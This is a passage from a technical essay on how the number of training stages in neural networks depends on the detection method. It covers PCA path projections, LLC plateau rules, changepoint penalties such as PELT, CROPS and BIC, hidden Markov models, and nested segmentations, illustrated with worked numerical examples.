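The rule rejects the false turn because it does not appear in the third plot. The rule could not accept a turn elsewhere in the run either, since a parabola has only one vertex. The nearest vertices in the plot of components 1 and 3 come about 32% and 68% of the way through, too far from the middle for a moderately careful observer to match them with the false turn. For an ideal random walk, counting forms is therefore much safer than counting turns in a single plot.

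However, only one plot keeps the test from wrongly identifying this false turn as a form. The best-fitting circles in the first two plots have centres at (0, 0), so the centres are projections of the same point, as the rule requires.

The other checks differ in how much evidence they add. Hoogland and colleagues show that, at a form, each score must either be momentarily flat or equal the form's own coordinate on that component. In the regression model, the scores that were not flat were 45, 64 and 68, and the forms' coordinates were 45, 61 and 63. In the language model, the scores were 109, −31 and 33, and the coordinates were 99, −21 and 33. These match fairly well, but the false turn in the random walk satisfies the condition exactly, because the second score is flat there and the first and third pass through zero, which is the supposed form's coordinate on those components.

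Their derivation also contains a stricter condition. If y is a score and q is the form's coordinate, then at the time of the form

(y − q)y′ = 0 and (y′)² + (y − q)y″ = 0

where y′ and y″ are the score's velocity and acceleration. Hoogland and colleagues compare their data with the first equation only. If y differs from q, the first equation makes the velocity zero. If y equals q, the second does. So an exact form requires all three scores to stop moving at the same moment. Yet they report no such stops in the path as a whole, only in some of its two-dimensional projections.

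The forms they found must therefore satisfy the rule approximately, and the result depends on how much disagreement one allows. They look for sharp points and for places where many neighbouring circles nearly coincide, and they judge both by eye. The plateau rule also depends on a tolerance, but here the tolerance has no stated value.

### Distances, timing and content

After locating a form, Hoogland and colleagues run one check that doesn't use smoothing. They plot the squared distance between the network's outputs and the form at every checkpoint. Near an ordinary minimum, this distance grows with the square of the time from the minimum. Near a form, it should grow with the fourth power, which gives the curve an unusually flat bottom.

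A careful version of this check would detect the random walk's false turn. Between the middle of the run and a point a tenth of the run away, the squared distance from the supposed form rises by less than 4% when measured with only the first two components, but by about 33% with all three. The shape of the minimum has to be measured, because any smooth minimum looks flat on a plot that shows a much larger range.

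The form's position also has to come from the plane plots, as it does in the study, because a flat curve is weak evidence if the centre was chosen to produce it. For almost any point on a smooth path in three dimensions, some centre makes the squared distance flat to this order, since there are three conditions and the centre has three coordinates. Hoogland and colleagues list no coordinates and plot no distance for the earliest of the four forms in the regression model, so this check supports only the other three.

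The timing of the four forms is weak evidence that the projection did not produce them. They occur at about 2,500, 34,500, 106,100 and 168,900 steps in a run of 500,000, well before the middle, where a plain random walk would turn. However, a plain random walk is too simple a comparison for a whole training run. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that complete runs look more like a walk whose steps shrink exponentially. Such a walk moves mostly at the start, so its turns also come early.

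Better evidence would be a form with a recognisable meaning that the components alone do not have. Hoogland and colleagues looked for this in the language model by examining the predictions to which each form assigns extreme values. In the first form, high values often went to places where the next token begins with a space, and low values to places where it does not, which they interpret as a rough preference for keeping words short. But the form's coordinates are 99, −5 and 14, so it points almost entirely along the first component, which has the same pattern. The pattern shows what the first component represents, but not that anything changed at step 7,000, when the form occurs.

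The second form is more convincing. Its coordinates are −21, 33 and 30, so no single component dominates. Many of its high values are at places where the text repeats an earlier pair of tokens, so the model could predict the second token from the earlier pair. The second component does not show this pattern in the same way. The form also occurs around the time the model finishes developing attention heads that copy such repetitions. The study gives no comparable interpretation for the forms in the regression model, whose stage count is in dispute.

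The defence still lacks a measured rate of false forms. Researchers could simulate many random walks with drift and shrinking steps, smooth them in the same way as the real paths, and mix them with real runs. People who did not know which were which would then look for forms. The four forms in the regression model would mean little if people also found about four in a typical walk, but they would be strong evidence if people found only one in every hundred walks. Hoogland and colleagues argue that simultaneous features in all three plots are unlikely to come from smoothing. This is plausible, but the plots share their scores, so they are not three independent tests.

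### Changes outside the first three components

The projection can also hide stages. The first three components leave out about 22% of the variance in both transformers, and a change that moves the outputs only in the remaining directions would not appear in any of the plots.

How easily this happens depends on when the change occurs. If the outputs jump a distance d in an entirely new direction after a fraction p of the checkpoints, the jump contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance. A jump halfway through the run contributes 0.25d², but an equally large jump after 90% of the checkpoints contributes only 0.09d², so PCA gives it about a third of the weight. In the regression model, the third component holds 5% of the variance, so a jump that contributes less than this could easily be left out.

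The fraction p is a fraction of checkpoints, not of training steps. Saving more checkpoints early in training therefore weights early changes differently than spacing checkpoints evenly does, and may produce different components from the same run.

So the absence of a form is poor evidence against a stage. In the language model, Hoogland and colleagues found forms near two of the four boundaries identified using the LLC. The other two boundaries may be less important, or the changes there may lie mostly outside the three components. A fourth component would recover some of the missing variance. But it would also increase the number of plane plots from three to six and make the rule for forms stricter, so someone could keep more of the signal and find fewer forms.

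### Analysing many runs together

Later work using PCA relies less on the shape of a single path. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained a family of transformers on regression problems. Some were trained on only a few distinct tasks, some on up to 32,768, and one kind on a new task every time.

A trained model of this type can behave like either of two known methods. One is ridge regression, which works on both new and familiar tasks. The other is more accurate on the training tasks but requires the model to have memorised them. Carroll and colleagues gave every checkpoint of every model the same 512 input sequences and ran a single PCA on all the outputs. They then added the two known methods to the same plot without using them to compute the components.

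The second component tracked the difference between ridge regression and the memorising method. Models trained on an intermediate number of tasks first bent towards ridge regression and then moved towards the memorising method. Comparing their paths with these two methods shows what the models were approaching at the bend.

In the joint analysis, a pattern common to all the runs is also less likely to arise by chance. Independent random walks head in unrelated directions, so no two components can describe many of them well. With ten such walks of equal size, the first two components together would account for only about 17% of the variance. But if all the runs followed the same smooth path, they would all show the same false turn in the projection. The most useful evidence is therefore how the bend changes with the number of training tasks.

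The first two principal components in Carroll and colleagues' study accounted for 27.5% of the variance, so two points that look close in the plot could be far apart in the full space. The researchers therefore also measured the distance from each model's outputs to both methods directly. They also tracked the loss on new tasks, which fell and later rose again in the models whose paths bent towards ridge regression. Neither measurement depends on PCA, and together they support a real change of direction during training, although the study does not use the bends to count stages.

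### Whether to subtract the average

A basic choice in PCA can change where a turn appears. Carroll and colleagues follow the standard procedure of centring the data, which means subtracting its average before finding the components. Xu (2026) deliberately skips this step in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, which tracks the weights of a 51-million-parameter language model and measures their movement from the starting point. In each of the model's eight blocks, the first component accounts for 78% to 81% of the squared movement.

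Centring keeps a steady drift in the analysis but gives it less weight. Xu overstates this effect in arguing that centring would remove the drift and spread it over the other components. If the weights move evenly from 0 to 10 along one direction, centring changes the range to −5 to 5. The weights still move the same distance, but their average squared value falls from 33.3 to 8.3. A steady drift therefore counts for a quarter as much, and other movements have more influence over the components.

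Leaving the data uncentred also raises the first component's expected share for a random walk from 61% to 81% (8/π²), according to an extension of Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's calculation. The first share that Xu reports is therefore no higher than a random walk without drift would produce. Xu has other evidence that the structure is more than chance, including that it disappears when the same model is trained with a different type of optimiser.

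For stage detection, the position of the bend matters more than the share. In a centred random walk, the sharpest bend in the plot of the first two components comes halfway through the run, but without centring it comes about 36% of the way through. In a run of 500,000 steps, omitting centring would move the false boundary from step 250,000 to about step 180,000.

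## The view that the penalty or threshold sets the count

Most detectors have a setting that controls how readily they report a boundary. If the count depends mainly on this setting, the regression transformer has no particular number of stages, and researchers can get almost any number by adjusting the setting. Statisticians know this problem well from changepoint detection, the search for times when the statistical properties of a series change.

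### Charging for each changepoint

A changepoint method needs a measure of how badly a division fits the data. One common choice replaces each segment with its average, adds up the squared differences between the data and these averages, and divides by the variance of the noise. This misfit never rises when one adds a changepoint in the best place, and it reaches zero when every data point is its own segment. To avoid that outcome, the method charges β for each changepoint and picks the division that minimises

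C(segment 1) + … + C(segment m + 1) + βm

where C is the misfit of a segment and m is the number of changepoints.

A series of ten 0s, ten 3s and ten more 0s, with a noise variance of 1, has an average of 1 and a misfit of 60 when treated as a single segment. Three segments fit it perfectly but add a penalty of 2β. The best division therefore has two changepoints if β is below 30 and none if it is above 30.

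In *Selective review of offline change point detection methods*, Truong, Oudre and Vayatis (2018) break each method into a measure of misfit, a search procedure and a constraint on the number of changes. They warn that a method with too small a penalty detects changes that are only noise, while one with too large a penalty detects only the biggest changes or none.

The best-known penalties come from general rules for comparing statistical models. If each changepoint adds p parameters to the description of n data points, Akaike's information criterion (AIC) sets β = 2p, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) sets β = p ln n. A change in the average adds two parameters, the position of the change and the new average. For 1,000 points, the penalty per changepoint is therefore 4 under AIC and about 13.8 under BIC.

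Even when the data meet these rules' assumptions, no single rule suits every series. Haynes, Eckley and Fearnhead (2014), in *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems*, simulated series that matched their model exactly. With ten true changepoints, both AIC and BIC tended to find too many. When the number of true changepoints grew in proportion to the length of the series, BIC found too few.

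Another option is to learn the penalty from examples. *Learning Penalty for Changepoint Detection via Automatic Feature Extraction* (2025) trains a model to predict a suitable β, using series with regions labeled as containing a change or not. Training runs rarely have these labels, except in toy cases like the two-mode linear network.

### Finding the best division

A series of 190 checkpoints has 2¹⁸⁹ possible divisions, far too many to try one by one. A popular shortcut, binary segmentation, finds the best single changepoint, splits the series there, and repeats this on each part. It can miss changepoints that reduce the misfit enough only in combination. In the series of 0s and 3s, the best single changepoint lowers the misfit from 60 to 45. This reduction of 15 is less than the penalty of β = 20, so binary segmentation stops and reports one segment, even though three segments would bring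 the total of misfit and penalty down to 40. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses this shortcut on checkpoint curves from language models.

Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2012), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, introduced a fast method that always finds the minimum, called Pruned Exact Linear Time (PELT). It builds on an older recursion. Let F(s) be the lowest cost for the first s points. If the last changepoint before s comes at t, the best division up to t is already known, so

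F(s) = the minimum over t < s of F(t) + C(points t + 1 to s) + β

PELT shortens this search by permanently discarding some values of t. For the misfit used here, it drops t once F(t) + C(points t + 1 to s) is at least F(s). From then on, a division with its last changepoint at s will always do at least as well as one with its last changepoint at t, so the answer stays exact. Under certain conditions, including that the number of changepoints grows with the data, computing time grows only in proportion to the length of the series.

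Two researchers who run an exact search with the same data, misfit and β will get the same minimum cost, but they still have to agree on β.

### Every penalty in a range

Haynes and colleagues' method, Changepoints for a Range of Penalties (CROPS), finds every division that is optimal for some β between two limits. It uses the fact that, for each number of changepoints m, the cost of the best division plotted against β is a straight line. The line starts at the division's misfit when β = 0 and is steeper for larger m. The lowest line at each β gives the optimal count, so the count never rises as β increases.

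CROPS runs PELT at both limits. If the two counts differ by more than one, it calculates where their lines cross and runs PELT again there, repeating this until no gaps are left to check. In Haynes and colleagues' example, the results were:

| β | Number of changepoints |
|---|---|
| 5.5 | 16 |
| 6.2 | 13 |
| 7 | 10 |
| 8.2 | 8 |
| 11 | 7 |

Doubling the penalty thus reduces the number of segments in the same series from 17 to 8. The crossing at β = 7 also shows that the extra changepoints contribute little, since going from 7 to 16 changepoints reduces the misfit by only 63, an average of 7 for each one added.

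Some counts don't occur at any value of β. In this example, no value gives 9 changepoints, because going from 8 to 9 improves the fit less than going from 9 to 10. Getting exactly 9 requires fixing the count in advance and searching for the best division with 9 changepoints.

### Penalty and slope tolerance

Raising the tolerance in the plateau rule for the LLC adds boundaries, whereas raising β removes them. With β, a changepoint is kept only if it improves the whole fit enough, so a small shift that lasts a long time can count as much as a large, brief one. The tolerance applies to the slope of the fitted curve at a single point, regardless of how long the pause lasts or how much changes on either side of it.

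Methods can also place the boundaries differently. On a curve with three flat levels and two jumps, the changepoint method above puts its boundaries at the jumps, while the plateau rule puts them on the flat levels.

The regression transformer shows how much the tolerance can matter. Hoogland and colleagues divide its run into five stages. The LLC rises over the first two, falls over the next two and rises again over the last. If it never changes direction within a stage, its slope crosses zero only at about 40,000 and 320,000 steps, so a tolerance of zero would give three stages. (The loss also suggests three, but with boundaries at 1,000 and 40,000 steps.) The other two boundaries depend on the tolerance. When Hoogland and colleagues relaxed it further, they found four more candidate boundaries, giving nine stages in total.

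Changing a single setting can therefore produce all three counts. However, Hoogland and colleagues label the boundary at 320,000 steps a near-plateau in their list of possible substages, which is puzzling because the LLC appears to change direction there. They also relaxed the tolerance only once, so it is unclear whether the count would stay at nine or rise if they relaxed it further.

### Eleven stages on a smooth ramp

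A penalty chosen by a standard rule can still divide a series in which nothing abrupt happens. Consider a signal that rises at a constant rate from 0 to H over n evenly spaced points, with independent noise of standard deviation σ. If we divide it into k equal segments, each covers a rise of H/k, and replacing the slope with a flat line leaves an average squared error of (H/k)²/12. Apart from the noise, which adds roughly the same amount for any modest k, the total cost is

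nH²/(12σ²k²) + βk

(This charges β per segment instead of per changepoint, which adds the same amount to every division.) The first term falls as k grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of segments:

k = (nH²/(6βσ²))^(1/3)

For n = 1,000, H = 1, σ = 0.1 and the BIC penalty β = 2 ln n, this is 10.6, so the method gives about 11 segments. The table shows the count for other choices.

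| Ramp | Approximate number of segments |
|---|---|
| Original example | 11 |
| AIC penalty, β = 4 | 16 |
| Ten times the BIC penalty | 5 |
| Half as much noise | 17 |
| 8,000 points instead of 1,000 | 20 |

The last two rows suggest that better data may not settle how many stages there are. Measuring the signal more precisely or saving more checkpoints increases the number of false stages, because both make it easier to detect that a flat line does not fit.

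Varying the penalty β over a wide range can reveal this problem. If the signal jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through instead of ramping up, one changepoint reduces the misfit by about 25,000 and further changepoints barely reduce it. The count therefore stays at two segments for β from roughly 14 to 25,000. On the ramp, the count falls from 11 to 1 over a similar range, reaching 1 only when β exceeds 6,250. So the penalty largely sets the count when a signal drifts, but has little influence when the signal's changes are large and abrupt.

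Haynes and colleagues had the same problem with measurements from a borehole, where abrupt changes mark new layers of rock but the average also drifts slowly within a layer. The BIC penalty gave 218 segments. They then plotted the misfit against the number of segments and looked for an elbow, the point after which extra segments barely reduce the misfit. The elbow suggested about 12 segments, which looked far more sensible.

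The elbow is less reliable when there may be no abrupt changes. On the ramp, the misfit for one to five segments is about 8,300, 2,100, 930, 520 and 330. A plot of these numbers bends sharply at around three segments, so someone looking for an elbow would probably find one.

A null result needs a similar check, because the effect of a penalty β depends on the scale of the misfit. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), a study of how online discussion of AI in education changed over time, applies PELT to the monthly shares of 17 topics. It finds no changepoint at penalties from 5 to 50 and concludes that the changes were gradual. Methods that require a fixed number of changepoints returned the number requested, from one to five. But topic shares are small, and if nobody rescaled them, 40 months at a typical distance of 0.1 from the average would have a total misfit of only 0.4. Even a perfectly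 abrupt change could not then reduce the misfit by 5, the smallest penalty tested.

### Straight lines and correlated noise

One way to handle the ramp is to fit sloping segments. *cpop* (Fearnhead and Grose, 2022) describes software that fits connected straight lines and adds a penalty of β for each change of slope. The software needs only one segment for a straight ramp.

Training curves usually bend, however, and a smooth bend causes the same trouble in a milder form. If the signal follows Hx² as x goes from 0 to 1, the same reasoning gives

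k = (nH²/(45βσ²))^(1/5)

which is about 2.8 for the earlier numbers. The method would report three straight segments, again without any abrupt change. The count now varies with the fifth root of the data and the penalty instead of the cube root, so it is less sensitive to both.

Some researchers fix the number of line segments instead. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studies attention heads that continue repeated patterns. It fits three straight segments to a curve and dates the heads' emergence to the point where the first two meet. This is a reasonable way to date a clear change, but it cannot show how many changes there were, because every curve gets three segments.

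Correlated noise can also add false segments. The usual penalties assume that errors at different checkpoints are independent. If errors persist, the signal will stay above its trend for a while and then below it, and each of these periods can look like a segment with its own average. Suppose each error equals 80% of the previous one plus new independent noise. The average of a long segment then has about nine times the variance it would have with independent errors of the same size, so a penalty that works for independent noise could be too small by a factor of about nine.

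Fearnhead and Grose recommend looking at the divisions over a range of penalties when the assumptions fail. In one of their simulated series, the noise grew over time, and assuming it was constant added two false changepoints in the noisier part. In another, with three true changes and occasional large errors, the software found 11 changepoints. Requiring at least 10 points between changes removed the false ones, but requiring 40 made the software miss the first true change.

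Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, model slow drift as a random walk and let each error depend on the last, so a changepoint has to stand out from both. Many training signals wander like random walks, so this should reduce the number of false stages. It also rules out gradual stages by definition, because a slow change in the network would count as drift. Hoogland and colleagues explicitly allow stages to be gradual, so this method would cover fewer kinds of stage than theirs.

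Smoothing the LLC curve before a changepoint search makes overcounting worse. Neighbouring points on the smoothed curve have strongly correlated errors, so running PELT with the BIC penalty on it would probably give far too many boundaries.

Few training studies have enough checkpoints for these refinements. *The Ignition Index* (2026) applies PELT to 19 checkpoints of two Pythia language models, with at least three checkpoints per segment. The signal is an index calculated from tests of the models' layers. In the model with 410 million parameters, the average index rises from 39.57 to 66.02 at step 256, and PELT detects a changepoint there. It detects none in the model with 1.4 billion parameters. The two runs may differ only in degree, because PELT does not count a change that improves the fit by even slightly less than β.

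### Choosing the number of hidden states

Hidden Markov models divide a run another way, by treating it as a series of moves between a limited number of hidden states, each with its own typical values, and estimating how likely each move is. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, fitted these models to training runs. At each checkpoint they calculated 14 statistics of the network's weights, such as their overall size and spread. For most tasks they trained 40 networks that differed only in their random seed and fitted one model to the set, holding out 20% of the runs for validation.

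Hu and colleagues chose the number of states with the lowest BIC, which adds a penalty for every parameter in the model to a measure of how poorly the model predicts the data. They say they used BIC because it tends to select simpler models, which are easier to interpret. That is a good practical reason, but it does not imply that BIC recovers a true number of states.

As alternatives, they also tried a hidden Markov model that used only the overall size of the weights (their L2 norm) and k-means, which groups similar checkpoints without considering their order. They used BIC to choose the number of groups in each case.

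| Task | 14 statistics | L2 norm only | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 6 | 15 | 16 |
| Modular addition, stabilised | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| CIFAR-100 images, destabilised | 5 | 15 | 16 |
| Sparse parities | 6 | 13 | 16 |
| MNIST images | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Most of the k-means counts equal the limit of 16 groups that Hu and colleagues set. In the first two columns, the L2 norm gives higher counts than the 14 statistics, but BIC also penalizes each added state much less for the L2 norm. With 14 statistics, each state needs 14 averages and 105 variances and covariances, so going from five states to six adds 130 parameters, including the extra transition and starting probabilities. With one statistic, it adds only 13. The fit can also improve more with each new state when there are 14 statistics, so the penalty does not explain the whole difference in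 counts.

The CIFAR-100 result resembles the ramp. All 40 networks passed through the same five states in the same order, and Hu and colleagues describe the training as smooth. The weights grew larger at every transition. A model whose states have fixed averages has to split a steady increase into pieces, so these five states may be convenient sections of one gradual process.

The number of states in a model also differs from the number of stages in a run. The model for modular addition has six states, but three runs that Hu and colleagues describe in detail passed through two, three and four of them on the way to low loss. The penalty setting was the same for every run, so it cannot explain this difference, which came from the paths the networks took.

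Later work provides some evidence that the count can stay the same when the criterion changes. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) applied the same 14 statistics to Pythia-style language models trained on the same text in different orders. They used five states, following earlier work, and when they also tried every number from 1 to 20, AIC and BIC both selected five. BIC penalizes each parameter more than AIC does for any series of eight or more observations, so their agreement suggests that the count of five does not depend on one exact penalty. However, both criteria rely on the same statistical model and would share any tendency to divide smooth change into separate states.

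Testing the model on new runs doesn't remove this tendency either. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks trained on data that change over time, using a model that cannot return to a state it has left. It selects the number of states by BIC, then checks how well the model predicts runs from a random seed not used for fitting. This check guards against states that fit the noise of particular runs. But if every run contains the same smooth ramp, dividing the ramp more finely will also improve predictions for new runs.

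### A stage that depends on the boundary rule

In some studies the disagreement concerns the rule itself, and no adjustment of a penalty would resolve it. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a small transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten numbers. They followed the loss, the LLC and the parts of each head that determine which numbers it copies. The main model went through three stages:

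- **Initial learning.** The loss falls steeply and the LLC rises for about the first hundred steps.
- **Head overlap.** The loss and the LLC are fairly flat, and the two heads copy overlapping ranges of numbers.
- **Vocabulary splitting.** The LLC falls as the heads divide the numbers between them, each covering separate ranges.

Urdshals and Urdshals placed these boundaries by eye, looking for changes in several measures at once. They point out that if they had put boundaries only at peaks and troughs, and had not examined the heads, they would not have defined the head-overlap stage. The main model would then have two stages.

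They attribute this alternative rule to Hoogland and colleagues, whose full rule also accepts places where the slope is merely small. That addition would probably not restore the missing stage. The LLC rises before the flat period and falls after it, so the plateau rule would treat the whole period as the turning point between two stages.

The overlap between the heads is visible in the weights whichever rule is used. Urdshals and Urdshals are therefore describing a real condition of the network, and the rule determines only whether that condition counts as another stage.

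### Testing the penalty at equal counts

In the strongest version of this view, the penalty alone explains the disagreement. Every signal would contain the same candidate changes, ranked in the same order, and the penalty would determine only how many a detector reports. Two detectors that report the same number of boundaries should then put them in the same places.

The regression transformer allows a rough test, because Hoogland and colleagues report four LLC boundaries and four forms in the path of its outputs.

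| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLC boundary (step) | 1,000 | 40,000 | 126,000 | 320,000 |
| Form (step) | 2,500 | 34,500 | 106,100 | 168,900 |
| Gap in steps | 1,500 | 5,500 | 19,900 | 151,100 |
| Later time divided by earlier | 2.5 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.89 |

The counts match, but the times differ, most clearly in the fourth pair, where they are about 30% of the run apart. Relaxing the LLC tolerance does not close this gap, because the nearest extra candidate, at 220,000 steps, is more than 50,000 steps from the form. This is evidence that the two signals respond to at least partly different changes.

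The strength of the evidence depends on the matching tolerance, the largest gap that still counts as agreement. The first and second pairs match if we allow a gap of 10,000 steps, and three pairs match if we allow 20,000. If we instead allow times to differ by a factor of 1.2, which suits a process that slows down, the second and third pairs match. Truong and colleagues advise keeping the tolerance smaller than the shortest distance between true changepoints. That distance is 39,000 steps if we use the LLC boundaries as the reference, so the fourth pair doesn't match under any tolerance they would accept.

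Three matches out of four is more than chance would predict if the forms were equally likely to fall anywhere in the run. About 28% of the run lies within 20,000 steps of an LLC boundary, so only about one of the four forms would land there by chance. But changes tend to come early in training, which makes matches near the start less surprising.

The two rules also detect different events, pauses in the LLC and turns in the output path, and one underlying change could produce both at slightly different times. Hoogland and colleagues also give the period during which the path circles each form. The second form's period runs from 30,000 to 40,000 steps, ending at the LLC boundary, and the third's from 90,000 to 125,000, ending 1,000 steps before the boundary. In both cases, the end of the period and the boundary could well reflect the same change. The fourth form's period ends at 190,000 steps,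 far from 320,000.

The counts are equal partly by accident, because Hoogland and colleagues did not analyse forms in the last stage, after 320,000 steps, and a complete search might have found a fifth form.

A proper test would apply one rule to the LLC and the output path of the same run and vary its penalty or threshold over a wide range. No published study appears to have done this. A linear penalty can skip some counts, so the test should also find the best division of each signal with exactly one boundary, two boundaries and so on. If the two signals' divisions agreed at every count, the penalty would explain most of the disagreement. If each signal kept a stable count over a wide range of penalties but the boundaries fell in different places, the penalty alone could not explain the disagreement for that network.

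Both signals would also need to be measured at the same checkpoints. By the ramp formula with the BIC penalty, the same smooth rise with the same noise would give about 2.5 times as many segments at the output path's 5,000 checkpoints as at the LLC curve's 190.

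## The view that coarse and fine stages nest

Two different counts can also both be right, just as a play has both acts and scenes. A researcher who reports three stages and another who reports nine may be describing the same training run at different resolutions.

### A run with two correct counts

The deep linear network shows how this can happen. Suppose its data contain four modes, and that it again starts from a₀ = 0.001 with τ = 1. The formula for its learning times gives:

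| Strength of mode | 10% learned | 90% learned | Pause before the next mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 1.07 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 4.55 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 4.74 | 10.23 | – |

A rule that requires a pause of at least 1 finds two stages, and a rule that accepts a pause of 0.05 finds four. Both counts are correct because the network learns four modes one after another, and a long pause in the middle separates them into two pairs.

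Data with a hierarchy of categories could plausibly produce such groups. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) trains a two-layer linear network on Saxe and colleagues' hierarchy of living things. Throughout training, it measures influence, which is how strongly one training example affects the network's behaviour on another. The influence between examples changes sign when the network moves on to finer distinctions, and peaks when the network starts learning a new level of the hierarchy. For instance, training on a canary might help the network with salmon while it is learning to separate animals from plants, but hinder it once it has to tell birds from fish.

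A hierarchy in the data doesn't guarantee nested stages, though. If the pauses between levels are all about equally long, the network learns one level after another, and there is no reason to group some of the levels into a longer stage.

### Exact and approximate refinement

One division refines another if it contains all of the other's boundaries. For example, a division with boundaries at steps 10, 40 and 70 refines one whose only boundary is at step 40. Each finer stage then lies inside a single coarser stage. A division can refine another with the same number of boundaries only if the two are identical.

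Two divisions of a run can fail to nest in a mild way or a serious way. The mild way is called mutual refinement, where each division is finer in a different part of the run. For example, two divisions of a 100-step run might share a boundary at step 50, while one adds a boundary at 25 and the other adds one at 75. In the serious way, the boundaries cross, so a stage in one division overlaps a stage in the other but neither contains the other. If one division has a single boundary at 40 and the other has a single boundary at 60, the stage from 40 to 100 overlaps the stage from 0 to 60 in this way.

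Real signals are noisy, so boundaries have to be matched within a tolerance. One division refines another if each boundary in the coarser division can be paired with a different boundary in the finer one that lies within the tolerance. If two boundaries could share a match, a division could count as refining one with more stages than itself. In the regression transformer, for example, the forms at 106,100 and 168,900 steps are both within a factor of 1.35 of the LLC boundary at 126,000 steps, but only one of them can be paired with it.

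Some standard scores are unsuitable for testing refinement. Truong and colleagues describe the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between a boundary in either division and the nearest boundary in the other. Extra boundaries can increase this distance, so a perfectly nested pair can score badly. Recall, the share of reference boundaries that have a boundary in the other division within a set margin, does not penalise extra boundaries. But a division with a boundary at almost every checkpoint has a recall close to 1 whatever the reference is, so recall needs a comparison with chance.

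### Allowing for refinement and for chance

Researchers in computer vision met this problem when they asked people to divide photographs into regions. For *A Database of Human Segmented Natural Images*, Martin, Fowlkes and colleagues (2001) collected 150 divisions of 50 images from 10 people. The number of regions people drew in the same image could differ by a factor of 10. One person might outline a group of puppies where another outlined each puppy, and Martin and colleagues did not want to count that as disagreement.

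They therefore defined an error that is zero wherever one division refines the other. Let R₁(p) and R₂(p) be the regions that contain pixel p in the two divisions. The error at p is

|R₁(p) \ R₂(p)| / |R₁(p)|

which is the share of the first region that lies outside the second. The global consistency error averages this over the image, does the same with the two divisions swapped, and takes the smaller result. The local version takes the smaller value at each pixel before averaging, so it also forgives mutual refinement.

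The global error averaged 0.11 for two divisions of the same image and 0.39 for divisions of different images. A cut-off of 0.16 misclassified only 5.9% of pairs. The comparison with different images is essential because the error is also zero if one person leaves the image whole or makes every pixel a separate region. When Martin and colleagues tested a computer program against people, they made it produce the same numbers of regions as the people had.

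The formula works equally well with training steps in place of pixels. Comparing the LLC stages with the stages between forms gives a global error of 0.04 for the language model and 0.22 for the regression model, so the language model's divisions are closer to nesting. However, these numbers have no baseline, and the averages for photographs cannot serve as one.

Brain research offers a way to correct for chance in a sequence. According to *The neural basis of event segmentation*, people who divide an experience into large and small events tend to end the large ones where small ones also end. Geerligs, Gözükara and colleagues (2022), in *A partially nested cortical hierarchy of neural states underlies event segmentation*, looked for a similar pattern in brain scans of 265 people watching an eight-minute film. They located the moments when each small patch of the cortex switched from one stable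 pattern of activity to another. The typical length of these stable patterns ranged from 4.5 to 27.2 seconds, depending on the area.

Suppose that two patches have N₁ and N₂ boundaries among n time points, and that O of these coincide. If the boundaries were unrelated, we would expect E = N₁N₂/n to coincide. The relative overlap is

(O − E) / (min(N₁, N₂) − E)

Relative overlap is 0 when boundaries coincide only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when every boundary in the patch with fewer boundaries also appears in the other. For example, if two patches had 60 and 20 boundaries across 193 time points, the number in the scans, about 6 would coincide by chance. If 13 coincided, the relative overlap would be 0.49. The measure is undefined for a patch with a boundary at every time point, because the formula becomes 0/0.

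The overlap was significantly above chance for 85% of all pairs of patches, but it was not 1, so Geerligs and colleagues call the hierarchy partially nested. They also compared boundaries from one group of viewers with those from a separate group. The pattern of overlap was similar (correlation of 0.69), which suggests that noise shared between brain areas did not cause the overlap.

Their figure of 85% counts pairs whose boundaries overlap more than expected by chance, which can include pairs whose boundaries mostly differ. Finding that boundaries coincide also does not explain why they do. *Temporal propagation of neural state boundaries in naturalistic context* accepts that the boundaries form a nested hierarchy but notes that how the states spread across the cortex is unknown.

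### Nesting that comes from the method

Some methods produce nested divisions from any data, even pure noise. For example, relaxing the tolerance in the plateau rule can only add boundaries, because every point that meets the strict tolerance also meets the looser one. The nine LLC stages of the regression transformer therefore had to refine the five, so their nesting is not evidence of a hierarchy.

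The five LLC stages also nest within the three stages in the loss, since the loss boundaries at 1,000 and 40,000 steps are both LLC boundaries. But Hoogland and colleagues found these boundaries with the LLC and observed that they also appear in the loss. They did not locate them separately in the loss, so the exact match is partly a result of how they reported it.

Smoothing can guarantee nesting as well. *Scale-Space Filtering* (Witkin, 1983) smooths a signal with Gaussian (bell-shaped) weightings of every width and follows its inflection points, where the slope switches between rising and falling. As the width shrinks, new inflection points appear in pairs, but existing ones do not in general disappear. Each new pair splits an interval between inflection points into three, so the intervals form a tree. Heavy smoothing shifts features, so Witkin identifies them at broad widths and locates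 them at narrow ones.

This tree exists for any signal. It could reproduce the divisions that people see in a curve, but also many that nobody sees. Witkin therefore preferred intervals that persist over a wide range of smoothing widths, and these matched people's judgements much better.

The same test would also work for the extra boundaries in the regression transformer. Each of the four is an inflection point in the curve of LLC against log time, so researchers could vary the smoothing and see how much it takes to remove the point. Hoogland and colleagues varied the tolerance instead, which cannot distinguish a lasting feature from a brief wobble in the curve.

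Binary segmentation also nests automatically because it never removes an earlier cut. An exact search has no such restriction. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2024), in *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem*, fix the number of cuts and pick the division with the smallest squared misfit. For the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, this gives:

| Method | Segments | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Best single cut | 1, 2, 3 / 4, 5, 6 | 4 |
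| Best two cuts | 1, 2 / 3, 4 / 5, 6 | 1.5 |
| Two cuts by binary segmentation | 1, 2, 3 / 4 / 5, 6 | 2.5 |

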